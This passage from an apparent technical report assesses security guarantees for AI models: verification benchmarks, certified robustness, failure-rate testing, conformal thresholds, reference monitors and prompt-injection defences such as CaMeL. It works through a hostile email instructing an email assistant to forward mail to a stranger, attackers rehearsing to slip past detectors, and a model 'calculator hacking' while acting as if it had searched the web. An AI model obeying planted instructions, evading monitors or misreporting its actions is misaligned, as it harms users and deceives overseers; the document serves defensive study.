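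Another benchmark, cersyve, has control systems with two to six inputs, and the property must hold in every state within a bounded space. Three verifiers settled all 12 problems, proving the property for six of them. A proof like this doesn't depend on a list of example inputs, so it avoids one of Goodfellow and Papernot's objections.

Results for networks that process images are more mixed. The largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but in some of them the attacker can change only one pixel. For three road-sign networks with fewer than two million parameters each, no verifier proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

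Transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, are especially hard to verify. The competition included two tiny ones for images, with about 70,000 parameters each. When the attacker could change every colour value by one step on a scale of 0 to 255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. Another verifier, ACT, reported that all 200 held, and nobody produced a counterexample. But the designers had already removed every case for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would have received the same score.

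The usual summary for image classifiers is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within the radius alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues include figures for six classifiers whose developer calls them state of the art. All six are CNN-7 convolutional networks trained to be certifiable. The table shows the highest certified accuracy for each dataset and radius.

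| Dataset | Largest change to each colour value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The model has no certificate for about a fifth of the images it classifies correctly when the limit is 2/255. With a limit of 8/255, it misclassifies more than 40% of images even without an attack. The images are also small, 32 pixels across in CIFAR-10 and 64 in TinyImageNet.

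Some of the shortfall comes from the verifier. A wider version of the first model was right more often on unaltered images (85.37%), but its certified accuracy was 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on another 14.33% of the images. If most of those were safe, the wider model would be more robust than the first, but nobody can currently prove it.

### What has been proved about text

A word can't be changed by 2/255 as a pixel can, but language models turn words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a verifier can work with those. To certify a text classifier against word swaps, the defender lists the permitted substitutes for each word, draws a box around their embeddings and bounds the network's outputs for every point in the box. A sentence of 20 words with five substitutes for each has 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, possible versions, and a single calculation can cover them all. Ladner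 and colleagues cite research on certifying word substitutions that goes back to 2019. The guarantee applies only to substitutes on the list, and an attacker can use other words.

A benchmark in the 2026 competition, safeNLP, allows broader changes. One of its two classifiers recognises medical questions, and the other recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The designers altered characters and words in each sentence, had an LLM reword it, and drew the smallest box that contained the embeddings of all the versions. The classifier had to give the correct answer everywhere in the box. The two best verifiers settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

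These results are limited evidence about real sentences. The proof covers only the classifiers, which have about 4,000 parameters each, and not Sentence-BERT, the much larger model that produces their embeddings. A rewording that the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 failures aren't necessarily 662 attacks.

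*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gets closer to an LLM. It describes a method for checking whether a tiny change to the embeddings of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, can alter the next token. The method relies on estimated bounds and a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, tests found some false certificates. With a factor of 2, they found none in 450 cases, some on a smaller model, but the share of cases certified at a radius of 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%. The result is encouraging, but it is test evidence rather than a proof. The check also covers only one token, and an assistant's reply may contain hundreds.

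A guarantee against attacks that add text is easier to get, because nobody has to analyse the model. Suppose a filter blocks a certain harmful request, and an attacker appends up to 20 words of gibberish to it. The defender can run the filter on the whole message, then with the last word removed, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and block the message if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One of them is the original request, so the attack fails whatever the added words are. This method, called erase-and-check, requires 21 checks per message, each of which could raise a false alarm. If the attacker can insert the words anywhere, the method is impractical, because there are about 3 × 10²² ways to remove 20 words from a 120-word message.

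The guarantee also covers only requests that the filter already blocks in their original form. With the email assistant, a stranger writes the whole message, so there is no harmless or already-blocked original for it to resemble. Proving that the assistant treats similar wordings of an attack the same way wouldn't stop the attack.

### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, but computers round. To adapt the earlier example of rounding, suppose a network's last step is

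*y* = (*x* + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰,

and it answers "stop sign" if *y* is positive. For any *x* between 0.1 and 1, a proof about exact numbers correctly concludes that *y* is at least 0.1. On an ordinary computer *y* comes out as 0, and the network gives the other answer. No sensible network contains such large numbers, but a much smaller rounding error can have the same effect on an input that is very close to the boundary between two answers. An attacker could search for such inputs.

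This problem has affected the competition. In earlier years the organisers accepted a counterexample if it met the stated limits to within a small tolerance. One verifier could therefore prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the slightly relaxed one, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the counterexample's input has had to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run it on a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, they give the verifier that found it full points but don't count the result against verifiers that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results on another system.

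A verifier can deal with part of the problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, claim that its results allow for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the proof also has to match the deployed model's arithmetic. The order of additions on an LLM server can depend on its load, so either the proof would have to cover every possible order or the developer would have to fix one.

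Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 entries in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 such answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave none, even though its developers had used an AI coding tool to write it in two months. The organisers eventually want every verifier to produce a written proof whenever it reports that a property holds, so that others can check the result without trusting the verifier.

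### Is a certified model more secure?

Cullen and colleagues think that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main objection is that a certificate doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the input. It gives a radius around the input within which the answer stays the same, but that answer may already be wrong. A classifier that calls everything a stop sign would have an unlimited certified radius on every image. Randomised smoothing could also certify a wrong answer that an attacker had planted during training (see the earlier section on tampering).

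This seems to contradict an earlier proof by Mangal and colleagues. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the system acts only on inputs with a certified radius of at least ε. The original input must then lie within ε of the one the system received, so the attack has not changed the model's answer.

A model that takes a single number as input shows how both can be right. It classifies numbers below 0 as "stop sign" and numbers above 0 as "speed limit". An attacker moves a genuine stop sign from −0.3 to 0.2, a distance of 0.5. The model now classifies it as "speed limit" with a certified radius of 0.2, so a successful attack can have a certificate, as Cullen and colleagues say. But a system that requires a radius of 0.5 will reject this input, as Mangal and colleagues say. An attacker who can move the sign by 1 can still get it accepted by putting it at 0.7. The system would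 also reject the unaltered sign at −0.3, so the requirement affects honest users too.

The certificate is useful against tampering only if the attacker is limited to small changes. If so, it shows that any tampering didn't change the model's answer, though it doesn't show that the answer was right. Evtimov and colleagues found that most relevant attackers of deployed systems had no such limit.

An attacker can sometimes get outside the radius with tiny changes if the certificate uses the wrong kind of distance. A colour image sized for VGGNet-16 consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each ranges from 0 to 1 and the certificate has an ℓ2 radius of 1.16, as in the smoothing example. If the attacker changes every number by 1/255, which nobody would notice, the ℓ2 distance is √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. The certificate doesn't cover this change, though the change might not fool the model.

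Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers can do more than make small numerical changes, but regard resistance to such changes as a minimum requirement. They argue that no one can write down a general definition of "looks the same to a person" that a verifier could use. A second model could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both models at once. These difficulties are a good reason to study small numerical changes first, but a model that resists them may still be insecure, and a minimum requirement for cameras may have no useful equivalent for emails.

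Their best argument is that certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under every attack within the radius, including attacks nobody has invented. This assumes that images with different correct labels are far enough apart, which they say holds for standard datasets. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked nearly perfect in earlier tests, but no new attack can break a correct certificate within its stated bound. The first model in the table will classify about 66% of similar images correctly under any attack that changes no colour value by more than 2/255.

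Cullen and colleagues also complain that practitioners have no good way to choose between certification methods. A radius of 2 means little to someone who doesn't know how far apart ordinary inputs are, and researchers rarely compare how much computing different methods need. This is still largely true. The verification competition makes such comparisons, but none of the 13 entries in 2026 was a smoothing method. Mangal and colleagues recommend the method based on *K* for systems that must certify each answer as they produce it, but that doesn't help anyone whose model uses standard attention.

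The remaining objection is that the word "guaranteed" could mislead users. Cullen and colleagues worry that a company that believes its model is certifiably robust may drop its other protections. They present no evidence of how users interpret certificates, and call for research on it, but the worry is reasonable. A precise description would help, because "66% of CIFAR-10 test images, with each colour value changed by at most 2/255" is hard to mistake for a promise that the model is secure. Cullen and colleagues also advise developers to show certificates only to trusted people, because an attacker who knows where no adversarial example exists can search elsewhere.

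Certificates seem most valuable for systems like ACAS Xu, which have a few measurable inputs and properties that engineers can state in advance. They also allow fair comparison of image classifiers if everyone uses the same distance and radius. For the email assistant, nobody has proposed a limit on a stranger's text that is both realistic and small enough for a verifier to handle. A useful proof would probably have to be about what the assistant can do after reading the text.

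## How low a failure rate can testing establish, and does it hold against an attacker?

A developer who can't prove that the email assistant is secure can still test it and count how often it fails. These counts can support an accuracy-bounded policy, which tolerates failures up to a stated rate. With enough tests, that rate can be quite low for ordinary email. But an attacker who chooses what to send can make the same assistant fail far more often than it did in the tests.

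### Stating the policy

A policy for the assistant might be that at most one in a thousand emails from strangers causes it to send a message the user did not ask for. To make this exact, let *O*(*x*) be the probability that the next email is *x*, and let fail(*x*) be 1 if the assistant breaks the rule on that email and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate, summed over all possible emails, is

*p* = Σ fail(*x*) · *O*(*x*).

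The policy requires evidence, with confidence 1 − δ, that *p* is at most ε. We set ε to 0.001, and δ might be 0.05, for 95% confidence. If the true failure rate were above one in a thousand, the system would then pass the test at most 5% of the time. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proposes guarantees of this form for systems such as self-driving cars, and calls *O* the operational profile.

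A failure rate is meaningful only for a specified source of inputs. If the assistant always responds to the same email in the same way, it either fails on that email or doesn't, so the only randomness is in which emails arrive. The same assistant might fail on 0.01% of the emails a dentist receives and 1% of those received by a journalist whom strangers often try to trick.

### How many tests a low rate takes

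Suppose the developer draws *n* emails independently from *O* and the assistant handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result doesn't rule out therefore satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = δ.

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln δ. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ ln(1/δ) / *n*. At 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, which gives

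*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 0.1%. Establishing a rate of at most one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the required numbers of trials rise to about 4,600 and 4.6 million.

A single failure in the 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%. If the developer then fixes the fault and reruns the same 3,000 emails, a result with no failures proves little, because the developer made the fix with those emails in view. Similar trials also provide less evidence, so 3,000 variations on ten templates may be worth little more than ten trials. Someone also has to judge whether each reply broke the policy, and if they miss a fifth of the failures, the bound rises by a quarter.

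The sampling step in randomised smoothing uses a similar bound. The bound's assumption about where the samples come from is safe here, because the defender makes the noisy copies.

Engineers met this limit long before LLMs. Flight-critical parts of commercial aircraft should fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. By the rule above, showing this through tests alone would take 3 billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of flying. Even ten thousand machines running in parallel would need more than three centuries. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical methods cannot quantify reliability at this level. They also found that models that extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults still require too much testing. Running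 several separately written versions of a program doesn't solve the problem either, because the calculation of their combined reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

Littlewood also concludes, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

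Aircraft engineers can also rely on evidence other than tests, such as a specification and code that people can review. Bensalem and colleagues think ultra-high reliability is possible for conventional software for this reason, but unlikely for learned models. However, testing an email costs much less than testing a flight. A large developer could test 3 million emails, enough to establish a failure rate of one in a million for ordinary mail, if an automatic judge is reliable enough to assess the results.

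### What a small rate amounts to over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a 1% chance per attempt rises to roughly 60% over 90 attempts. To keep the overall chance below 1% for an attacker with 1,000 attempts, the rate per attempt would have to be about one in 100,000, and a developer would need 300,000 trials without a failure to support that rate. A security policy should therefore limit the chance that an attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts.

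The formula assumes that every request is equally hard, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that real ones may not be. Suppose a harmful request gets through 0.2% of the time. A tester who tries it 100 times has an 82% chance of seeing no success and may count it as safe, but an attacker who tries it 1,000 times has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, correct for this by estimating how the success probabilities are spread across requests. They assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Let *A*(*N*) be the share of requests on which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. Their forecast from a smaller number of attempts *n* is

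1 − *A*(*N*) ≈ (1 − *A*(*n*)) · (*n*/*N*)^α,

where α comes from the test results. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests with three automatic attacks, two models and two judges. Forecasts from 100 attempts per request missed the true share at 1,000 attempts by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method that treated the observed rates as the true rates missed by 12.04 points. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters was less successful than a trained attacker on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth, so a test with one attempt per request can rank attacks in the wrong order. The measured success rate also depended on the judge. The same attack on Llama-3.1-8B eventually succeeded on 97.55% of requests according to one judge and 87.99%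 according to the other.

Both models are old and fairly weak by the standards of October 2026, though the arithmetic should carry over to stronger ones. The more serious limitation is that each attempt is made without using earlier results. A person who learns from failures will usually need fewer attempts than the formula predicts.

### When attacks are rare

A detector can miss attacks or raise false alarms, and when attacks are rare, the false alarms can far outnumber the attacks it catches. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it flags 99 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 99 of its 10,098 alerts, or about 1%, are real attacks.

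In general, if a share *a* of requests are attacks, and the detector flags a share *d* of attacks and a share *f* of harmless requests, the share of alerts that are right is

*d* · *a* / (*d* · *a* + *f* · (1 − *a*)).

The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alert. If a person reviews each alert, they will read about a hundred harmless messages for every attack and will probably stop paying attention. For half of the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, the same as the share of messages that are attacks. If the filter blocks messages automatically, the user loses 1% of legitimate mail, which may be acceptable for newsletters but probably not for a law firm's correspondence.

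Testing can establish a low false-alarm rate, because honest senders don't rewrite their mail to set off the detector. About 30,000 harmless emails without a false alarm would support a rate of one in 10,000, as long as the mail doesn't change much afterwards. The 99% catch rate is much less certain, because it depends on what attackers decide to send.

### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

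So far the developer has tested a detector without adjusting it. Conformal risk control, introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), adjusts the detector's threshold to meet a target. For a target of missing at most 1% of attacks, it works as follows.

1. Collect 999 attack emails that the detector did not train on, and record the score it gives each one.
2. Start with the strictest threshold, which blocks everything.
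3. Loosen the threshold as far as possible while the number of missed attacks, plus one, stays at or below 1% of 1,000. This allows nine misses.

More generally, each case *i* has a loss *L*ᵢ(λ) between 0 and 1, which never rises as the setting λ becomes stricter. The developer picks the least strict λ for which

(*L*₁(λ) + … + *L*ₙ(λ) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most ε. If the developer already had the next attack, they could choose the threshold so that at most ten of 1,000 attacks, including that one, get through. If the next attack is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, it would then get through with a probability of at most 1%. The developer doesn't have that attack yet, but counting it as a miss in advance gives a threshold at least as strict.

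This guarantee is slightly weaker than that of the accuracy-bounded policy. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the expectation is over both the calibration data and the new case. An unlucky collection of 999 attacks can lead to a threshold that misses 1.5% of attacks, which is offset in the average by the lower miss rates from luckier collections. A developer who wants 95% confidence that this particular threshold misses no more than 1% could allow only four misses instead of nine. Very low targets also require a lot of data. The added 1 alone contributes 1/(*n* + 1), so a target of one in a million takes about a million example attacks.

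The method controls only the loss that the developer picks. A threshold that blocks every email meets any target for missed attacks, so the developer still has to check how much harmless mail gets through at the chosen threshold.

### What an adaptive attacker changes

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case could just as well have been any of the calibration cases. A refinement from October 2026, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, still relies on this assumption.

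An adaptive attacker deliberately breaks this assumption. A stranger who rehearses on a private copy of the detector will send only an email chosen because it scores below the threshold. The detector misses 100% of such emails, even though the developer calibrated it correctly.

In the formula for *p*, the assistant determines fail(*x*), but the people who write the emails determine *O*(*x*). If fail(*x*) is 1 for even one email, an attacker who finds that email can send only that one, which raises the failure rate to 100%. Clean trials on emails from another source can't rule this out, no matter how many are run.

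A low failure rate still makes an attack harder to find. An attacker guessing blindly would need about a million attempts to find a one-in-a-million failure, but real attackers don't guess blindly. When the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues got past a detector, it typically took only a few dozen attempts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also warns that jailbreaks can make rare failures significantly more common.

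### Bounds for a stated set of attacks

Several researchers have tried to extend statistical guarantees to account for attackers. *Conformal Risk Control* includes an extension to adversarial risk that scores each calibration case by its worst result over a stated set of alterations. The bound holds if attackers only alter emails in those ways and the original emails resemble the calibration data. Like a certified radius, it doesn't cover an attacker who writes an entire email from scratch.

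*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) relaxes the assumption that new cases resemble old ones, by giving more weight to the most relevant calibration cases. That may work well for spam that changes slowly, but it is unlikely to help with an attack unlike anything in the calibration data, because none of those cases would be relevant.

Bensalem and colleagues propose analysing the whole system first, for instance a simulated car in traffic, and then the learned component, such as the model that recognises pedestrians. They doubt that a model on its own can meet the required bound, so they pair it with a monitor. The monitor records the model's internal activity on past inputs, groups similar records and draws a box around each group. It accepts a new decision if the model's activity falls in a box of good past behaviour and rejects it if the activity falls in a box of bad behaviour.

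Two statistical bounds would support this monitor, one on the error rate among inputs that land in a given box and one on how often a future input lands outside all the boxes the monitor can confidently classify. Suppose 98% of inputs land in a box and at most 0.1% of the decisions there are wrong. The system still has to refuse the other 2% or handle them without a guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues leave the mathematics of combining the two bounds to future work. Both bounds assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, but an attacker could look for an input that produces good-looking internal activity and a bad decision, much as He and colleagues describe for prompt-injection detectors.

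A tester can better account for adaptive attackers by counting whole campaigns instead of single emails. If 300 independent teams, each with a week and a stated budget, all failed to make the assistant break its policy, the bound of 3/*n* would put the success rate of such teams at no more than 1%. The bound covers adaptive attacks because the teams can adapt freely. But the test is expensive, and the bound applies only to attackers of similar skill. It may no longer hold when attackers get better tools, as the results of Kurakin and colleagues suggest.

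### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some recent methods estimate failure rates far below what a direct count could detect. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) scores the severity of each response and concentrates the search on the worst. For example, suppose a tester keeps the worst-scoring tenth of the prompts, generates variations on them, and keeps the worst tenth of those. If 30% of the next round reach the severity of interest, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses.

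*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another shortcut, for estimating the failure rate on a single prompt. The researchers alter a model so that it produces harmful responses more often, then weight each response by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. A harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure.

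Neither shortcut solves the problem of where the test inputs come from. Eshra and colleagues draw their prompts from an artificial distribution, built from random numbers and another model's vocabulary, and they say their results do not estimate how often failures occur in use. Their method also relies on near misses to guide the search, and a backdoor that responds only to one exact phrase may produce none.

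#### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict from a small test how likely the worst of many queries is to produce a harmful response. Even a query that a model normally refuses may occasionally produce one, so they measure this probability, *q*, for every test query. They then convert each *q* into a score, −ln(−ln *q*), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

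Suppose one query in 100 has a *q* of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a *q* of at least 1%. Between these two points, −ln *q* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the scores follow a straight line, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 would then have a *q* of at least about 4.6%, and one in 100,000 at least about 13%.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. In 86% of their forecasts about misuse, the predicted probability was within a factor of ten of the true one. Their attackers did not adapt, and the test queries came from the same source as the later ones.

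The method does worse on less tidy data. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. This can happen when the test set lacks some rare kind of prompt that later turns up in use, because the line then describes only the common kinds. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts from the mildest family of attacks and the later prompts from harsher families, and the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

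They respond by training the model itself so that the forecast becomes more accurate. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The idea is promising, but the training needs examples of the rare inputs, and a developer facing a new attack doesn't have them.

#### Replaying real conversations

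OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often a model will misbehave with the rates observed after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the researchers later applied the same grader to real traffic. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates.

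Over 60 comparisons across three models, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On average, it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, mainly because many rates hardly changed.

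Its worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the test set-up and the real product, which a larger sample would not have removed. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

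| Forecast | Starting point | Typical accuracy | A large miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: share of requests that succeed within 1,000 attempts | 100 attempts per request | 1.66 percentage points off on average | 82.5% predicted, 88.6% observed |
| Jones and colleagues: worst of 90,000 queries | 900 queries | Within a factor of ten in 86% of misuse forecasts | The other 14% were off by more than a factor of ten |
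| Schwarzer and Niekum, using the same method: worst of 2,050 toxic prompts | 250 prompts | Too low for all eleven models | About 60 times too low in one example |
| Williams and colleagues: misbehaviour after release | Replayed conversations | Mostly within a factor of two to five | 1.7 per 100,000 predicted, 35.2 observed |

These forecasts can warn a developer about a problem before release, but errors of this size make them unsafe as upper bounds. Replay is also likely to miss very rare failures. If the simulation resembles real use, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

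### Who can meet an accuracy-bounded policy

Large developers can meet a stated failure rate for ordinary use, because they have traffic to test on, can run millions of trials, and can check their predictions after release. For common kinds of misbehaviour, a rate of one in 10,000 or even one in 100,000 seems realistic, with a margin for differences between the test and the product.

Outsiders can do something similar, but less precisely. When Williams and colleagues replayed a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A small firm that uses the email assistant could also test it on 3,000 of its own harmless emails. If there were no failures, the test would support a failure rate of at most 0.1% on similar emails.

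Against attackers, such a policy is realistic only where the operator can limit the number of attempts and the opportunity to practise. Suppose a bank offers an assistant only to verified customers, keeps the model private, and closes an account after ten suspicious requests. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker with one account succeeds about 1% of the time. A gang with 100 accounts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the bank also has to make accounts hard to get. Even then, the 0.1% estimate has to come from tests with attackers who adapted to the defence.

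Testing an assistant that reads email from anyone cannot establish a failure rate that holds against every sender. The developer could truthfully report that a stated number of skilled teams, each with a stated budget, tried to break the assistant and failed. A buyer could use that report to judge what an attack would cost, but not how often attacks will succeed once someone has found one that works.

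## Can the guarantee be moved from the model to the system around it?

A developer who can't rule out that some email will fool the assistant can still limit what a fooled assistant can do. The developer can add a reference monitor, a small program outside the model that must approve every action and that the model can't alter. Suppose the monitor refuses any message to an address outside the user's contact list. This rule holds even for an email that no tester thought of, because the monitor checks only the address, not the text that led the model to choose it. An engineer can verify the rule by reviewing a small amount of ordinary code, without having to analyze the model.

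### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, who supplied the earlier rule against sending a message after reading a file, also worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it only watches a run and stops it before a forbidden step. Such a policy has to meet these conditions:

1. Each run either obeys or breaks the policy on its own, whatever happens in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
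3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

The contact-list rule meets all of them. Pérez-Acle's rule that a program must eventually answer every request fails the third, because an answer could always still come later. In Schneider's own example, from online trade, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but it can't make the seller deliver, since the seller may do nothing.

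The user wants a ban on leaks from the mailbox, but such a ban fails the first condition because a single run isn't enough to determine whether information leaked. Monitors that claim to prevent leaks therefore enforce some stricter rule, which may also stop harmless runs. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper likewise rejects some safe programs, because it admits only a subset that can be checked.

A rule can meet the conditions and still be unenforceable. For example, "Answer within ten seconds" meets them, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. The monitor also has to see every relevant action, and the program it watches must not be able to change it. Seeing every relevant action is harder than it may seem. A rule about sending works only if the monitor covers every way to send, and Schneider warned that some of these may lie deep inside a system. The email assistant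 could, for example, put text into a calendar invitation, which then goes out to everyone invited.

### From checking answers to checking actions

In 2018, Papernot proposed a similar arrangement, called admission control, for models whose internal workings nobody can verify. The system runs the model in isolation and releases its answer only if the input and output together pass a test. One test looks for the training examples that produced the most similar activity inside the model. If they all have the label the model chose, that supports the answer. If their labels differ, the system withholds the answer. The model's own confidence is a worse test, because an attacker can often raise it by altering the input.

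For a classifier, this check is another detector, because no rule establishes which label is correct. Papernot acknowledged that a stricter test would often also reject more of the legitimate inputs, and that admission control needs a security policy first.

The email assistant is easier to control in one respect. It can affect anything outside itself only by requesting an action, such as sending an email, with the recipient and the text in separate fields. A programmer can write exact rules about those fields.

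Rules about the fields alone are not enough, however. The contact-list rule would let a fooled assistant email the user's colleague and ask for approval of a sensitive request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to warn against treating mail within an organisation as safe. The monitor can stop such a message only if it tracks whether the user or the stranger caused it.

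### Keeping the stranger's text away from the plan

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent (a model that can use tools) has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to build an agent that follows this principle, at least in part. Each reduces the range of tasks the agent can do.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
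|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the request itself |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
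| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the second model | Falsify the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the reply through the retrieved data; the pattern targets attacks in the prompt |

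The software developer Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which combines this pattern with code-then-execute and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where "capabilities" refers to these records.

### One hostile email, step by step

Suppose the user tells the assistant, "Summarise my three latest emails and send the summary to my manager." One of the emails, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the newest message in the mailbox to the stranger's address. A CaMeL-style assistant handles the request as follows.

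1. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches three emails, has them summarised and sends the result to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the emails and attaches a tag to each, recording its source and who may read it.
3. The reading model receives the emails. The hostile instruction may well fool it, but it has no tools, so all it can do is return text.
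4. The interpreter stores that text in a variable, along with the tags of all three emails. The planning model never sees it.
5. The program asks to send the contents of the variable to the manager. A policy in ordinary code receives the name of the tool, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

The attack fails at step 3, even if the reading model follows the stranger's instructions every time, because the program has no step that sends anything to the stranger and nothing in an email can add one.

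The policy in step 5 guards against attacks that leave the program unchanged. If the user had asked the assistant to send a report to the address in the latest email, the reading model would have to find that address, and a hostile email could make it return the wrong one. The program would then run as written and send the report to the stranger. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL tracks data because isolating the planner doesn't prevent this. The tag on the address records that it came from an email, so a policy can block its use.

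A message can also go to the correct recipient with the wrong content. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an assistant that has its reading model draft a reply to an email and then sends the draft. The reading model can also see the user's notes, and an injected instruction makes it quote them. An assistant without tags sends the notes to the attacker. Tags carry the restriction on the notes over to the draft, so the monitor can stop it.

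Tags can get in the way of the user's own request, too. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, represent confidentiality as a set of permitted readers. Only people who may read every source may read something derived from all of them. Suppose the first email went to the user and the manager from a colleague called Ben, the second was between the user and the manager, and the third is the stranger's. The readers of the summary are then

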